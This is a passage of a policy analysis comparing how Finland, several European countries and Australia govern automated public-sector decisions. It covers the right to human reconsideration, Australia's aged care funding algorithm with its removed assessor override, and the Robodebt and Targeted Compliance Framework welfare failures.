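Machine learning systems cannot make these decisions, because section 53e requires the authority to use "processing rules". The amendment to the Information Management Act, Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), defines these as rules that a natural person has drawn up in advance, which excludes rules a model derives from past cases. The KEHA Centre therefore uses only rule-based logic. Kela, the social insurance agency, excludes machine learning and statistical models from its automated decisions, and Valtiokonttori (2026), the State Treasury, excluded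 them in June 2026 for compensation claims against the state.

People also have to write the rules that determine which files leave the automated route, because those are processing rules too. The KEHA Centre's rules may pick out a file if, for instance, the jobseeker's declaration conflicts with other information the authorities hold. If the agency invites a jobseeker to comment before a decision and she writes a statement of her own, an official deals with it. A similar rule in a British tribunal would keep a program from having to interpret an email about family commitments.

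### What the person can demand

Section 53f lets an authority automate a decision about an individual only if that person can ask, free of charge, for reconsideration of every part of it. The request goes to the authority that made the decision, or to another with the same data controller (the body legally responsible for the personal data). Under section 53e, a program may not decide the request. The guarantee covers natural persons, not companies. It also does not apply if the automated decision grants what the person asked for and affects nobody else.

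Under the Act's general rules, in the 2023 version from Finlex (2003), the person has 30 days to request reconsideration in writing, with reasons. The authority must treat the request as urgent. It can change the decision, annul it or reject the request, and it must give a reasoned answer to the person's claims. Someone who is still dissatisfied can generally appeal to an administrative court.

The authority normally may not enforce a decision until the time for challenging it has passed, though there are exceptions, such as decisions that by their nature need immediate effect. This rule would help someone like Mr T, whose British tribunal went ahead while he still had seven days to ask for a judge. It helps much less when a program refuses someone a benefit, because that person goes without the money whether or not the authority enforces the refusal.

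Section 53g requires the authority to state in each automated decision that a program made it and where to find the "deployment decision", the document in which the authority approved the automated procedure. For jobseekers, that document is the KEHA Centre's decision of October 2024. It explains the legal basis at length but doesn't set out the processing rules, which it only lists as a supporting document. A jobseeker who reads it will learn that rules exist and that officials tested them, but not whether, for example, they handle fixed-term contracts correctly. She also cannot appeal against the deployment decision.

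Her route to a remedy is also more complicated than it appears from section 53f. Kela or an unemployment insurance fund decides whether to pay her benefit, relying on the employment statement. She can ask the employment authority to reconsider the statement, but she cannot appeal against it. She can only appeal against the payer's decision, first to the Unemployment Security Appeals Board and then to the Insurance Court. A mistake by one program may therefore need correcting at two agencies.

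The law doesn't require the official who reconsiders a decision to be senior, examine the source data or form a view before seeing the program's answer. An automated decision is one that no person has examined and approved, so an official who runs the file through the program again and signs the result might formally comply with the ban. The official must also answer the person's claims with reasons, which makes this harder, at least where she has explained what went wrong.

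### Written rules and named officials

Chapter 6a of Finland's Information Management Act requires authorities to name the people responsible for an automated decision system. The authority must record who is responsible for each of the chapter's duties, name one person for quality assurance before and during changes to the system, and name one for quality control and faults once it is running. The same person can presumably hold both roles. A British tribunal that replaced its Legal Officer with a program would also need to name the people responsible for it.

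The authority must also document the processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. The documents must show how the system avoids discrimination, establishes the facts, hears the person and gives reasons. Someone must check that the content is lawful, and the approved document must bear that person's name and the date. The authority must make sure that the software does what the documents describe, both before the system goes live and whenever it is changed. A change that requires a new assessment of the legal conditions also requires a new deployment decision.

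These duties address a problem seen in British benefits, where claimants may need to know whether an error came from the department's reading of the law or from the code. In Finland, the documents should show which it was. The authority must keep them for at least five years after it retires the system. For at least five years after each decision, it must also be able to show which rules determined the outcome and where a person took part.

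Officials in Finland can be criminally liable for how they do their jobs. Chapter 6a extends this liability to other public employees who carry out the chapter's duties, though they cannot lose their posts as a penalty under it. In October 2026 the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) called for changing the constitution's rules on official liability. According to Demokraatti's *EK* (2026), EK objects that individual officials are in principle responsible for all decisions, which supposedly prevents an authority from letting AI make even pre-programmed routine ones. EK wants to share responsibility more widely among managers and organisations.

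EK's complaint about routine decisions is hard to reconcile with the 2023 law, under which several agencies already automate them. EK has a better case on learning systems, which the definition of processing rules excludes. Personal liability may also make officials too cautious about a rule that will run a million times. But an official who may have to answer for a rule has a strong reason to test it, and if an organisation shares the responsibility among enough people, none of them may feel responsible.

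### Reopening the other files

Suppose the KEHA Centre's program misreads a date and its statements cost 5,000 jobseekers a day's benefit each. If 3% of them ask for reconsideration, the same as the British appeal rate, officials will correct 150 statements and leave 4,850 wrong.

Under section 28c of the Information Management Act, once the authority detects an error that could affect the content of decisions, it must take corrective measures without delay and document the error, its effects and the repair. Because the authority has to know which rules determined each decision, it should be able to list all 5,000 people affected, instead of searching for likely victims as Britain did with its pensioners.

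However, section 28c leaves the correction of past decisions to other legislation, where the duty is weaker. Under section 50 of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority *may* revoke a decision that rests on clearly incorrect facts or clearly misapplies the law, and decide the case again. It can do so on its own initiative within five years. A new decision that would be worse for the person generally requires her consent, unless the error is obvious and her own conduct caused it.

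The law permits bulk correction but doesn't expressly require it. A jobseeker who missed the 30-day deadline can still ask the authority to correct its error, but she cannot appeal if it refuses. She would have to argue that the authority was breaking its general duty to treat people equally, for example in a complaint to the body that supervises it. That argument seems strong where the authority has corrected 150 identical mistakes and knows about the rest.

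The correction could be quick, because the ban on automated answers applies to requests for reconsideration, not to corrections that the authority starts on its own. The authority could apparently fix the rule and run the 4,850 files through the program again, provided they still met the ordinary conditions for automation. Kela and the unemployment funds would then have to correct the payments. A fault that went unnoticed for more than five years would be harder to correct, because the authority may no longer have a record of the rules it used, and its power to reopen the earliest decisions will have expired.

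### Customs lets a program grant a request for review

Finnish Customs automates far more than the employment service does. In 2022, programs made 3.6 million of its about 3.76 million decisions, or 96%. Like Canada's visa department, it generally lets software approve but not refuse. If the program cannot accept a customs declaration, an official hears the customer and decides. The two exceptions are that a program can refuse a request to cancel an import declaration before clearance, and can cancel a declaration when the customer misses a deadline.

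Since 1 January 2024, Customs has also been able to automate part of reconsideration. Section 88 of the Customs Act allows a program to grant a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, or one that Customs' risk assessment shows to be clearly justified. Only an official may refuse the request or give the customer something other than what they asked for. The Administrative Procedure Act generally bans automated reconsideration, but more specific laws such as the Customs Act take precedence over it.

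The new claim or evidence matters because a fixed-rule program gives the same answer whenever it receives the same information. Customs has started with simple requests, such as those to cancel an import declaration after clearance for a parcel from a foreign web shop that collects VAT at the checkout under an EU scheme. If the applicant gives the number of the replacement declaration or adds a statement of reasons, the program can cancel the original declaration. Customs also automates some corrections to trade statistics, as long as they do not affect tax.

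This seems a sensible exception to the ban. The customer gets what they wanted sooner, and officials have more time for disputed requests. But automation removes a chance to discover repeated faults. An official cancelling the 40th declaration in a week for the same reason might ask why so many were wrong, whereas a program would just cancel it. To notice such faults, Customs would need to count the automated corrections by cause and have somebody look at the count.

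A decision that grants a customer's claim can also wrongly cost the customer money. For example, a woman who orders a book from abroad might choose the wrong product code on the customs form, one with a higher tax rate. The program would approve her declaration as submitted and charge her too much. Section 53f does not guarantee reconsideration in this situation. Customs normally offers it anyway, but she has to notice the overcharge first. If the form is confusing, thousands of people may choose the same wrong code, and Customs will record each case as decided in the customer's favor.

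### Who finds the faults

Riikka Koulu, a law professor at the University of Helsinki, and Terhi Esko, a researcher with a background in sociology, read every statement that organisations and others submitted while Finland was preparing general legislation on automated decisions. They criticise digital administration for overlooking ordinary citizens and turning them into quality controllers, according to the university's article about their study, which India Education Diary reprinted as *University of Helsinki*.

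This criticism has some force under Section 53f, because the person affected has to notice the mistake within 30 days, usually without seeing the rule that caused it. The authority wrote the rule and holds everybody's files, so it can find the fault much more easily. People who are ill, busy or unsure of the language are also less likely to ask for reconsideration, so an error in a rule that affects them could lead to very few requests.

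Section 28c requires the authority to monitor whether its automated decisions are correct, even if no one complains. Customs has officials handle some suitable cases by hand, choosing them partly by risk and partly at random. The immigration service began automating decisions in 2016 and now does so for eight types of residence permit. Its staff spend more time than before on quality assurance, testing and complicated files, according to a study by the think tank Demos Helsinki that Finér (2026) summarises in *Raportti* for the Kalevi Sorsa Foundation.

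This work is expensive, and the study found that automation had not brought the public sector quick savings. In Norway, an employee handling sick pay could once process more than 100 cases a day. After the welfare agency automated the easy cases, the number fell below ten because the remaining ones take longer. An authority that expected savings might be tempted to cut back on checking.

An agency may be too lenient when it checks its own decisions, as the American Board of Veterans' Appeals was. Chapter 6a would do little to prevent that. It doesn't specify how many decisions an authority must check or how often, and it doesn't require a random sample, an outside reviewer or published results.

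More published figures could show how far Koulu and Esko are right. Customs publishes the number of its automated decisions, but its account of the system does not include how many people asked for reconsideration, how many succeeded or how many faults its own checks found. Finnish authorities already have to document every fault they detect that could affect a decision. If they also recorded whether an official or a member of the public found each fault, and published the totals, it would be fairly easy to see who was doing the quality control.

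### Other European rules

The Finnish provisions work within Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by national law. For contracts and consent, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures" to protect her, which each country chooses. Finland chose free reconsideration by an official, along with the duties in chapter 6a.

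A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a person signs it. The EU's data protection authorities have advised that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to Sweden's public employment service, which since 2020 has used machine learning to help decide which jobseekers get more personal support. Officials formally make the decision, but Finér reports that they must give separate reasons if they depart from the system's recommendation. This gives officials who are short of time an incentive to follow the recommendation.

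France's Constitutional Council set stricter conditions in June 2018, when it reviewed the law that adapted French rules to the GDPR. A public authority may base an individual decision entirely on an algorithm only if it tells the person that it has done so and, on request, explains the algorithm's main features. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion. The person must be able to ask the authority to reconsider, and the official who reconsiders the decision may consult the algorithm but may not rely on it exclusively.

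The Council also ruled out basing a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. A model that has stopped learning might pass this test, but the Council also requires that the authority be able to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the system reached the decision in her case. That would be difficult for many modern models. Finland's requirement that a person must have written the rules is simpler to apply.

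Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act has allowed fully automated decisions only where a legal provision permits them and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. The Finnish route, in which an official makes the judgement and a program finishes the case, would not count as full automation there. A German authority also could not use section 35a to automate a discretionary decision merely because its officers always exercised that discretion the same way. Under section 24, an authority using automatic systems must also consider relevant facts that the person has reported and the program would not pick up.

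Section 35a does not itself require a human reviewer. In many cases the person can lodge an objection, and the authority then examines whether the decision was lawful and appropriate. But some German states have abolished this step for many types of decision. In those states, a judge may be the first person to examine an automated refusal properly, unless another law provides a safeguard.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation can let a program make significant decisions about people even when none of the GDPR's three exceptions applies. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as a disability benefit decision that uses medical reports. For other decisions, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

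The British Act doesn't specify that the person who intervenes must decide the whole matter afresh. It also treats a decision as automated only if there was no "meaningful human involvement", a phrase that ministers can define further by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, has long advised that a reviewer must weigh the program's recommendation against all the available information and have the authority to reject it. An official who opens every file but routinely approves what the program recommends would not meet that standard.

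## Australia's aged care assessment tool, which assessors cannot override

In Australia's home-care system, a trained assessor assesses every applicant and an official approves every result, but neither can change the funding level an algorithm assigns. The system, called Support at Home, pays for care and household help so that older people can keep living at home. It replaced two earlier programmes on 1 November 2025, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program data report 1 January* (2026).

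### From a home visit to a funding level

An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers in a digital form, the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026), non-clinical staff can complete home support assessments and clinical staff can complete comprehensive ones. An algorithm then places the person in one of eight funding levels. A second algorithm determines the person's place in the queue, a function that a Guardian article excerpted in Information for Practice's *Australians who need care because of age or disability shouldn’t be reduced* attributes to the tool. An official called an assessment delegate then issues the decision.

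According to internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law, the funding algorithm starts with what the person can and cannot do. It then accounts for how well the person's needs are already met, so a man whose daughter helps him shower may score differently from one who lives alone. Finally, it accounts for "compounding factors", which make a case more complex than others with similar abilities and help. The algorithm can also place someone in a separate programme of basic home support, or classify them as ineligible for ongoing help.

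The tool is a scoring algorithm that always produces the same level from the same answers. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls it rules-based. However, an official wrote in an email in the released papers that the compounding factors work through regression equations, which are formulas whose weights statisticians estimate from data. Finland's law might exclude that step, because it requires a person to have written the rules.

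A person given too little help may fall or have to move into a nursing home, and a later increase in funding can't undo either. Waiting also does harm. In June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, and over 6,400 had died while waiting, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. Those figures show that many applicants have little time to wait for a correction, though they don't show that the waits caused the deaths or that the algorithm caused the waits.

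An assessor gathers the facts, a delegate decides and the department reconsiders on request, so the arrangement formally has every tier that the earlier examples had. A person approves each file, but the delegate is not allowed to reject the program's output, which is the power that Miller, the New South Wales Ombudsman, would ask about.

### How the override disappeared

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early departmental guidance had promised assessors an override. The released papers show that the department withdrew it in the last weeks before the new law took effect. On 14 October 2025 an official circulated "dot points on override", which explained that delegates decide the funding level under section 78 of the Aged Care Act but must follow the criteria and methods that the rules prescribe.

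The department planned to tell assessment organisations on 31 October, the day before the change. Its draft email announced a new edition of the assessment manual, which allowed overrides only for short-term help, such as end-of-life care, and for residential care. Assessors were not to use an override to change someone's level of ongoing home support, for example from level 3 to level 4. The override button stayed in the software, and anyone who used it had to give a reason. The department said it would monitor the button's use and take a "supportive and educational approach" to organisations whose staff broke the new guidance.

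In its talking points, the department described the new text as a clarification based on "clear legal guidance". It said that section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets the criteria for each level and leaves no room to approve a different one. The same papers included a list of prepared questions, which were worded more bluntly. One began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement", and asked how anyone would know that the algorithm was right. The suggested answer was that the department had built it on data from more than 22,000 assessments and would monitor and update it. Another question was whether assessors could override the result for First Nations people. The answer was that they could not, but that they should consider using culturally appropriate tests.

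The legal argument for why a delegate could not depart from the rules does not explain why the government wrote rules that allowed no departure. The department withheld its legal advice from the released papers, so outsiders cannot check whether officials meant to remove the override or discovered late that their rules had removed it.

The 22,000 assessments are also weaker support than the prepared answer implies. They came from a three-month trial that began in April 2023, and the department hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a classification system running alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine funding, and an important condition of its opinion was the possibility that a person would still make the final decision. It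 did not review whether the system would perform well enough to remove that person.

Taylor Fry also found gaps in the data. Assessors used each of the incontinence and depression scales with fewer than 3% of participants (at most about 660 people), probably because most participants did not meet the criteria for those tests. This leaves limited data on people who do. Assessors also seldom used the tests of memory and thinking in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to.

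### The case for a fixed result

The department standardises the result because money for aged care is limited and it wants older people with similar needs to receive similar amounts. This is a serious argument, because an assessor who has just spent two hours with a frail man will find it hard to tell him that he must manage on level 3, and she loses nothing by choosing level 4. Suppose a budget of $100 million supports 4,000 people at an average of $25,000 each. If overrides raise the average by 5%, the same budget supports about 190 fewer people, who remain in the queue and whom the assessor never meets.

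Overrides may also favour people with a persistent family or a sympathetic assessor, much as the outcome of an American disability claim can depend on the judge.

But consistency only means that people who give the same answers get the same level. If the formula gives too little weight to incontinence, it will consistently give everyone with incontinence too low a level. If the department was worried about generous assessors, it could have kept the override and required a second signature, or compared how often each organisation used it. It had already planned to monitor overrides. Counting them by diagnosis, and by whether they raised or lowered the level, would have shown where assessors were too generous and where the formula set levels too low.

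The budget argument also looked weaker by November 2026. HeadTopics reports that Rebekha Sharkie, a member of Parliament, said the government had underspent by $1.4 billion in the previous financial year. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, blamed providers' limited capacity. If he is right, care is scarce even when there is enough money, and somebody still has to decide who gets it first. That supports having a consistent order of priority, but not necessarily one that assessors cannot correct.

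### What 989 requests for review show

A person who disagrees with their level has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. By early June 2026, about seven months after the change, the department had received 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions, according to Liao. It had received 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old arrangements, so the monthly rate had risen roughly tenfold. Liao gives these outcomes for the 606 requests that the department had finalised:

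| Outcome | Requests | Share of 606 |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Request withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Not accounted for | 65 | 11% |

The last row is the total minus the four published categories, which add up to 541, leaving 65 requests unaccounted for. Among requests that ended with the decision affirmed or changed, reviewers changed 132 of 224, a reversal rate of 59%. If the other 65 also ended in one of those two ways, the rate could be anywhere from 46% to 68%.

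As with the British and American figures, even an exact rate would be of little use for estimating how often the first decisions were wrong. The published outcomes don't separate changes due to corrected answers from those due to new evidence or worsening health. They also don't show how many changes raised the level.

The withdrawals are the largest group and the hardest to interpret. Some people may have dropped their request because a new assessment gave them what they needed, while others may have given up, moved into residential care or died. "No legal standing" could cover requests that came too late, came from a relative without authority, or concerned something that cannot legally be reviewed. If many of the 102 were complaints about the formula itself, the people who made them used the available procedure and found that it did not cover their problem.

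The tenfold rise is more informative than the reversal rate, though it has several possible causes. Press coverage encouraged people to complain, and the new programme changed what they could receive. Assessors could also no longer correct odd results, so older people had to challenge those results themselves, and some disagreements that assessors would once have settled probably became formal requests.

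Requests are still rare. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. At that pace, it would have completed about 117,000 in seven months, and fewer than 1% of those would have led to a request. By comparison, 3% of British work capability assessments led to an appeal. People assessed for aged care are older and often less able to write to a department within 28 days. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's media release *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the two commissioners stressed the need for accessible review as well as human oversight.

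### A reviewer with the same formula

Reconsideration can deal with case-specific errors. Suppose an assessor visits a woman with Parkinson's disease on a good morning and records that she can dress without help, though on most days she cannot. A reviewer who phones her daughter can correct the answer, and the algorithm may then produce a higher level.

Suppose that the assessor recorded everything accurately but the formula gives too little weight to symptoms that change from day to day. A reviewer who agrees that the level is too low may be unable to raise it. If section 81-10 prevents a delegate from choosing another level, it presumably prevents the reviewer as well, since merits review normally gives a reviewer only the first officer's powers. Considering the matter afresh then means putting the same answers through the same formula. A tribunal on appeal would have the same difficulty.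 A court might intervene if the code departed from the rules, or if the rules went beyond the Act, but probably not merely because a lawful formula undervalued a symptom.

The department's prepared answers did not explain how a reviewer could reach a different result from the algorithm's. On what happens if the client, the assessor or the delegate disagrees with the algorithm, the department cited the client's right to request reconsideration. The 132 changed decisions show that reviewers could change some outcomes, but corrections to the assessment answers could account for all of them.

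The department has tended to blame wrong results on what assessors enter, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. It could test that claim by having a second assessor, who has not seen the first one's answers, reassess a random sample of people. If the two assessors often recorded different answers and the tool gave different levels, that would support the department's claim. If they recorded the same answers and clinicians still thought the level too low, the formula would be at fault.

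One apparent fault in the rules concerns motor neurone disease, which can disable someone within months. A person who scores as fairly capable in March may be unable to stand by July. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) warned that an investigation confined to complaints would miss the main problem, the algorithm itself. On 3 June the government announced a priority pathway for people with the disease, after the tool had, in Liao's words, "repeatedly failed to recognise urgency in rapidly deteriorating cases".

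A whole group got a remedy, but it came after months of pressure from a charity, families and journalists, and no published account credits the department's reviewers with finding the fault. The remedy also depends on a diagnosis, so people with a different illness that progresses just as fast have the same problem and may have no charity to take it up.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026 and published a 104-page report on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that he believed officials had not understood important parts of the law they had drafted, and perhaps still did not. That view casts doubt on the talk of "clear legal guidance" a year earlier.

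Several of the Ombudsman's findings concern how faults in the tool could be discovered. He found that public information did not adequately explain how the tool turned an assessor's entries into a result, and called it a "technological black box". According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he also found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on the Robodebt scheme, one on transparency and routes to review and one on a body to audit automated decisions. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports his finding that the department made too little use of complaints to detect problems. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, he also found that the department did not enforce the quality checks in its contracts with assessment organisations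 or verify that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

The last finding is relevant to the department's defence, because if poor answers cause wrong results, the most obvious precaution is to check who enters the answers.

One official had argued in October 2025 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". The official and the Ombudsman may both be right. Regression equations are much easier to understand than most machine learning models, but people have to be able to see them, and the rules did not include them. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, eleven months after the algorithm became binding. The Ombudsman welcomed this but said it was not yet clear whether experts could use the information to reproduce an actual result. That is a sensible standard, because an expert who can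 reproduce results can also change one answer at a time and see which symptoms are given too little weight.

The department replied that it had tested the questions in 22,000 live trials and had used more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 to adjust the algorithm. Anderson answered that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may explain why the department's reply conflicts with evidence to a Senate hearing, which, according to Liao, revealed that the department had never trialled the algorithm before introducing it.

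The Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. His report includes a complaint from a family whose mother had a progressive neurological illness and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such complaints are good evidence that something can go badly wrong, but not of how often. His statement that a reasonable person would "lack confidence" in the system's fairness is a judgement about its law, checks and openness, and would hold even if most of the levels the algorithm assigned were right.

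The tool's accuracy will be difficult to measure because no independent test shows which level of support a person needs. Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire* explains that the scoring draws on experts' estimates of the support people would need, and that experts disagree. It adds that no studies have examined how well the assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It also argues that errors in the tool's 11 clinical tests compound when the algorithm combines them. If each test were wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, 43% of people who took all 11 would have at least one wrong score. That figure would be 14% for people who took three tests. Most people take fewer than 11, and one wrong score might not change a person's level.

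The most prominent of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations is to change the law so that delegates can substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. Others include an independent clinical evaluation, stronger audits, clearer explanations of how to seek review, and a full review of the legislation and the rules behind the algorithm. The department "noted" the recommendation on substitution and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. Ministers promised to consider the report carefully. They had also announced an independent review of the funding and priority mechanisms, due to report in the first half of 2027.

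### Editing, escalating or overriding

The government has preferred to add ways around the algorithm. The simplest lets staff correct the answers. Under the October 2025 guidance, a delegate who found an error could request a correction within 42 days of the decision. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that from 29 June 2026 a delegate could also return an assessment before deciding, so that the assessor could reopen it and change the entries. Previously, the software locked an assessment once the assessor finalised it, even if she then noticed a mistake.

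This is an improvement for the woman whom the assessor visited on a good morning, but it creates a bad incentive when the formula is at fault. An assessor who believes that a man needs level 5 but sees a result of level 3 can go back and record that he "cannot" shower, when he can with help. He gets the right funding based on a false record. The formula will then appear to work well in the department's data, and if the department uses those data to update it, the next version will be worse. An override would have left the answers accurate and recorded the disagreement. The delegate sees the results from before and after the edit, so the department could at least count how often an edit changed the level and ask why.

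Under an escalation process announced in July 2026, assessors can refer results to the department when the results seem wrong. Liao writes that staff can change the algorithm's inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the process "a sensible approach" and asked for more detail on how people could appeal. The Ombudsman doubted that it was enough. On 16 October the government announced a stronger form of review for some decisions, and a route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027.

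A route for exceptional circumstances can help a person whose situation the designers did not foresee, but it is poorly suited to a repeated fault. If the formula undervalues a symptom that 5,000 applicants share, none of them is exceptional, and a strict official could reject them all for that reason. The route would do more good if one team received every referral and counted them by diagnosis, as the American Appeals Council counted its remands by type of error.

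The opposition's bill, which Senator Anne Ruston introduced in 2026, would restore the override, so that qualified assessors could change a result they judged clinically wrong. HelloCare (2026) reports that notices would also have to explain how the tool was used, and that anyone assessed since November 2025 could seek reassessment. With an override, an assessor can correct a result without an ill person having to write a letter, and an assessor who sees hundreds of people is more likely than any of them to notice a pattern. Experiments give mixed grounds for confidence that her changes would make the results more accurate.

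The right to reassessment would still help only those who asked, the same weakness as Britain's invitation to underpaid mothers to apply for their arrears. Australia's department could avoid this because it holds the answers from each assessment in digital form. Once experts had corrected the formula, the department could rerun every assessment since November 2025 and write to the people whose level rose. Neither the bill nor the government's new routes appear to require this.

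In July the bill was before the Senate, where its passage depended partly on independents and small parties. A Senate committee that had been examining Support at Home since November 2025 later supported an override too. Its interim report of November 2026 made 19 recommendations, including changing the law immediately to allow human intervention at the point of assessment. The senators also worried that the new mechanism for people with complex needs was not flexible enough during assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Recommends Review of Aged Care Co-Payments and Algorithm Oversight*. Parliament was finishing its sittings for the year when the report came out, so assessors will probably enter 2027 without the power to change a funding level.

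## Two Australian welfare systems whose faults individual review did not stop

Reviewers in Australia's aged care system may be unable to change a result that follows from a faulty formula. Reviewers in two of the country's welfare schemes could cancel a debt or restore a payment, but the faults lasted for years. Under Robodebt, a government department kept using a method that tribunal members had rejected. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, software kept cancelling payments after Parliament had changed the law. Both schemes ran on fixed rules, not machine learning.

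### How income averaging produced false debts

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, used from 2015 to 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, and each fortnight's benefit depended on that fortnight's earnings. The tax office usually had only the total an employer had paid them over a year or some other long period. A program compared the two sets of records and, where they differed, the department asked the claimant to explain. If the claimant didn't answer or could no longer find their payslips, the program divided the tax office's total equally among the fortnights.

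Suppose a woman earned $13,000 in the first half of a year, or $1,000 a fortnight, and then lost her job. She claimed unemployment benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no earnings. The program spread the $13,000 over 26 fortnights and treated her as having earned $500 in each. When the scheme expanded in 2016, a claimant could earn $104 a fortnight without losing any benefit. Each dollar earned between $104 and $254 reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above $254 reduced it by 60 cents. An income of $500 would have reduced her benefit by $222.60 a fortnight. She therefore appeared to owe $2,893.80 for the 13 fortnights, although the department had paid her the right amount.

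Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but is unreliable for casual workers, students with summer jobs and people who move in and out of work. These people are also especially likely to claim benefits for part of a year. The department could have predicted this problem from the formula without reviewing any individual cases.

For years before Robodebt, the department compared its records with the tax office's, and its officers often asked employers for payslips before raising a debt. Under Robodebt, claimants had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes from several years earlier. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) quotes a passage in which the commission called the removal of "the human element" a key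 factor in the harm.

### Tribunal rulings that corrected one debt at a time

The woman in the example could ask the department for an internal review. If she found a bank statement showing when her wages stopped, the reviewer could reduce her debt to zero. But the reviewer would be treating the problem as missing evidence rather than a faulty method, and the program would go on averaging other people's incomes.

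If the internal review failed, she could go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member and law professor who had sat on social security tribunals for decades, set aside a debt based on averaging. He reasoned that an average was not evidence of what someone had earned in any particular fortnight, and that the department had to prove the debt. Other members also rejected averaging.

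The department did not appeal against these rulings or change its practice. An agency can't reasonably rewrite its policy whenever one tribunal member disagrees with it, but it can appeal against a ruling it thinks is mistaken. The department could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, which published its decisions. If it had won there, it would have had some authority for averaging. If it had lost, other claimants and their advisers would have learned that their debts might be unlawful. The first tier's social security decisions did not bind the department in other cases, and the tribunal did not routinely publish them. A claimant in Perth therefore had little chance of discovering that someone in Sydney had successfully challenged the same calculation.

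The department could also end a court case by correcting the disputed debt. In early 2019 Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the department recalculated it as zero before a judge could rule on averaging. The government conceded that averaging alone could not establish a debt in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato. The same month, lawyers filed a class action and the department stopped raising debts this way, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

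The royal commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, so officials already had reason to know what the tribunal later told them. The commission criticised the department for neither appealing against the tribunal's rulings nor acting on them. It also recommended that the tribunal publish first-tier social security decisions that raised important points of law or policy.

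When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a settlement of the class action in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. The department had collected about $751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts, and the settlement added $112 million in compensation. After the royal commission heard evidence of what officials had known, the claimants sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further $475 million.

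### When "must" became "may"

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, penalises job seekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefit, such as attending appointments or applying for a minimum number of jobs. Outside companies and charities, known as providers, set most people's tasks and report failures. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefit and imposes the penalties. Job seekers who accumulate enough failures enter a "penalty zone" if Services Australia considers them capable of doing the tasks. The next failure costs them one week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third leads to cancellation of the benefit, after which they must wait four weeks and apply again.

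Before each cancellation, an official considered whether the person had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law said that if someone had persistently failed to meet the conditions and had no reasonable excuse, the head of the department "must" impose the penalty. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", and officials also had to consider whether cancellation was appropriate in the person's circumstances. It might not be appropriate, for example, if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up later the same day.

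The software did not change, so it still cancelled the payment as soon as an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse. An official took part in every case, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the system constrained officials from exercising the new discretion, and that they did not consider it themselves, although the law now required them to.

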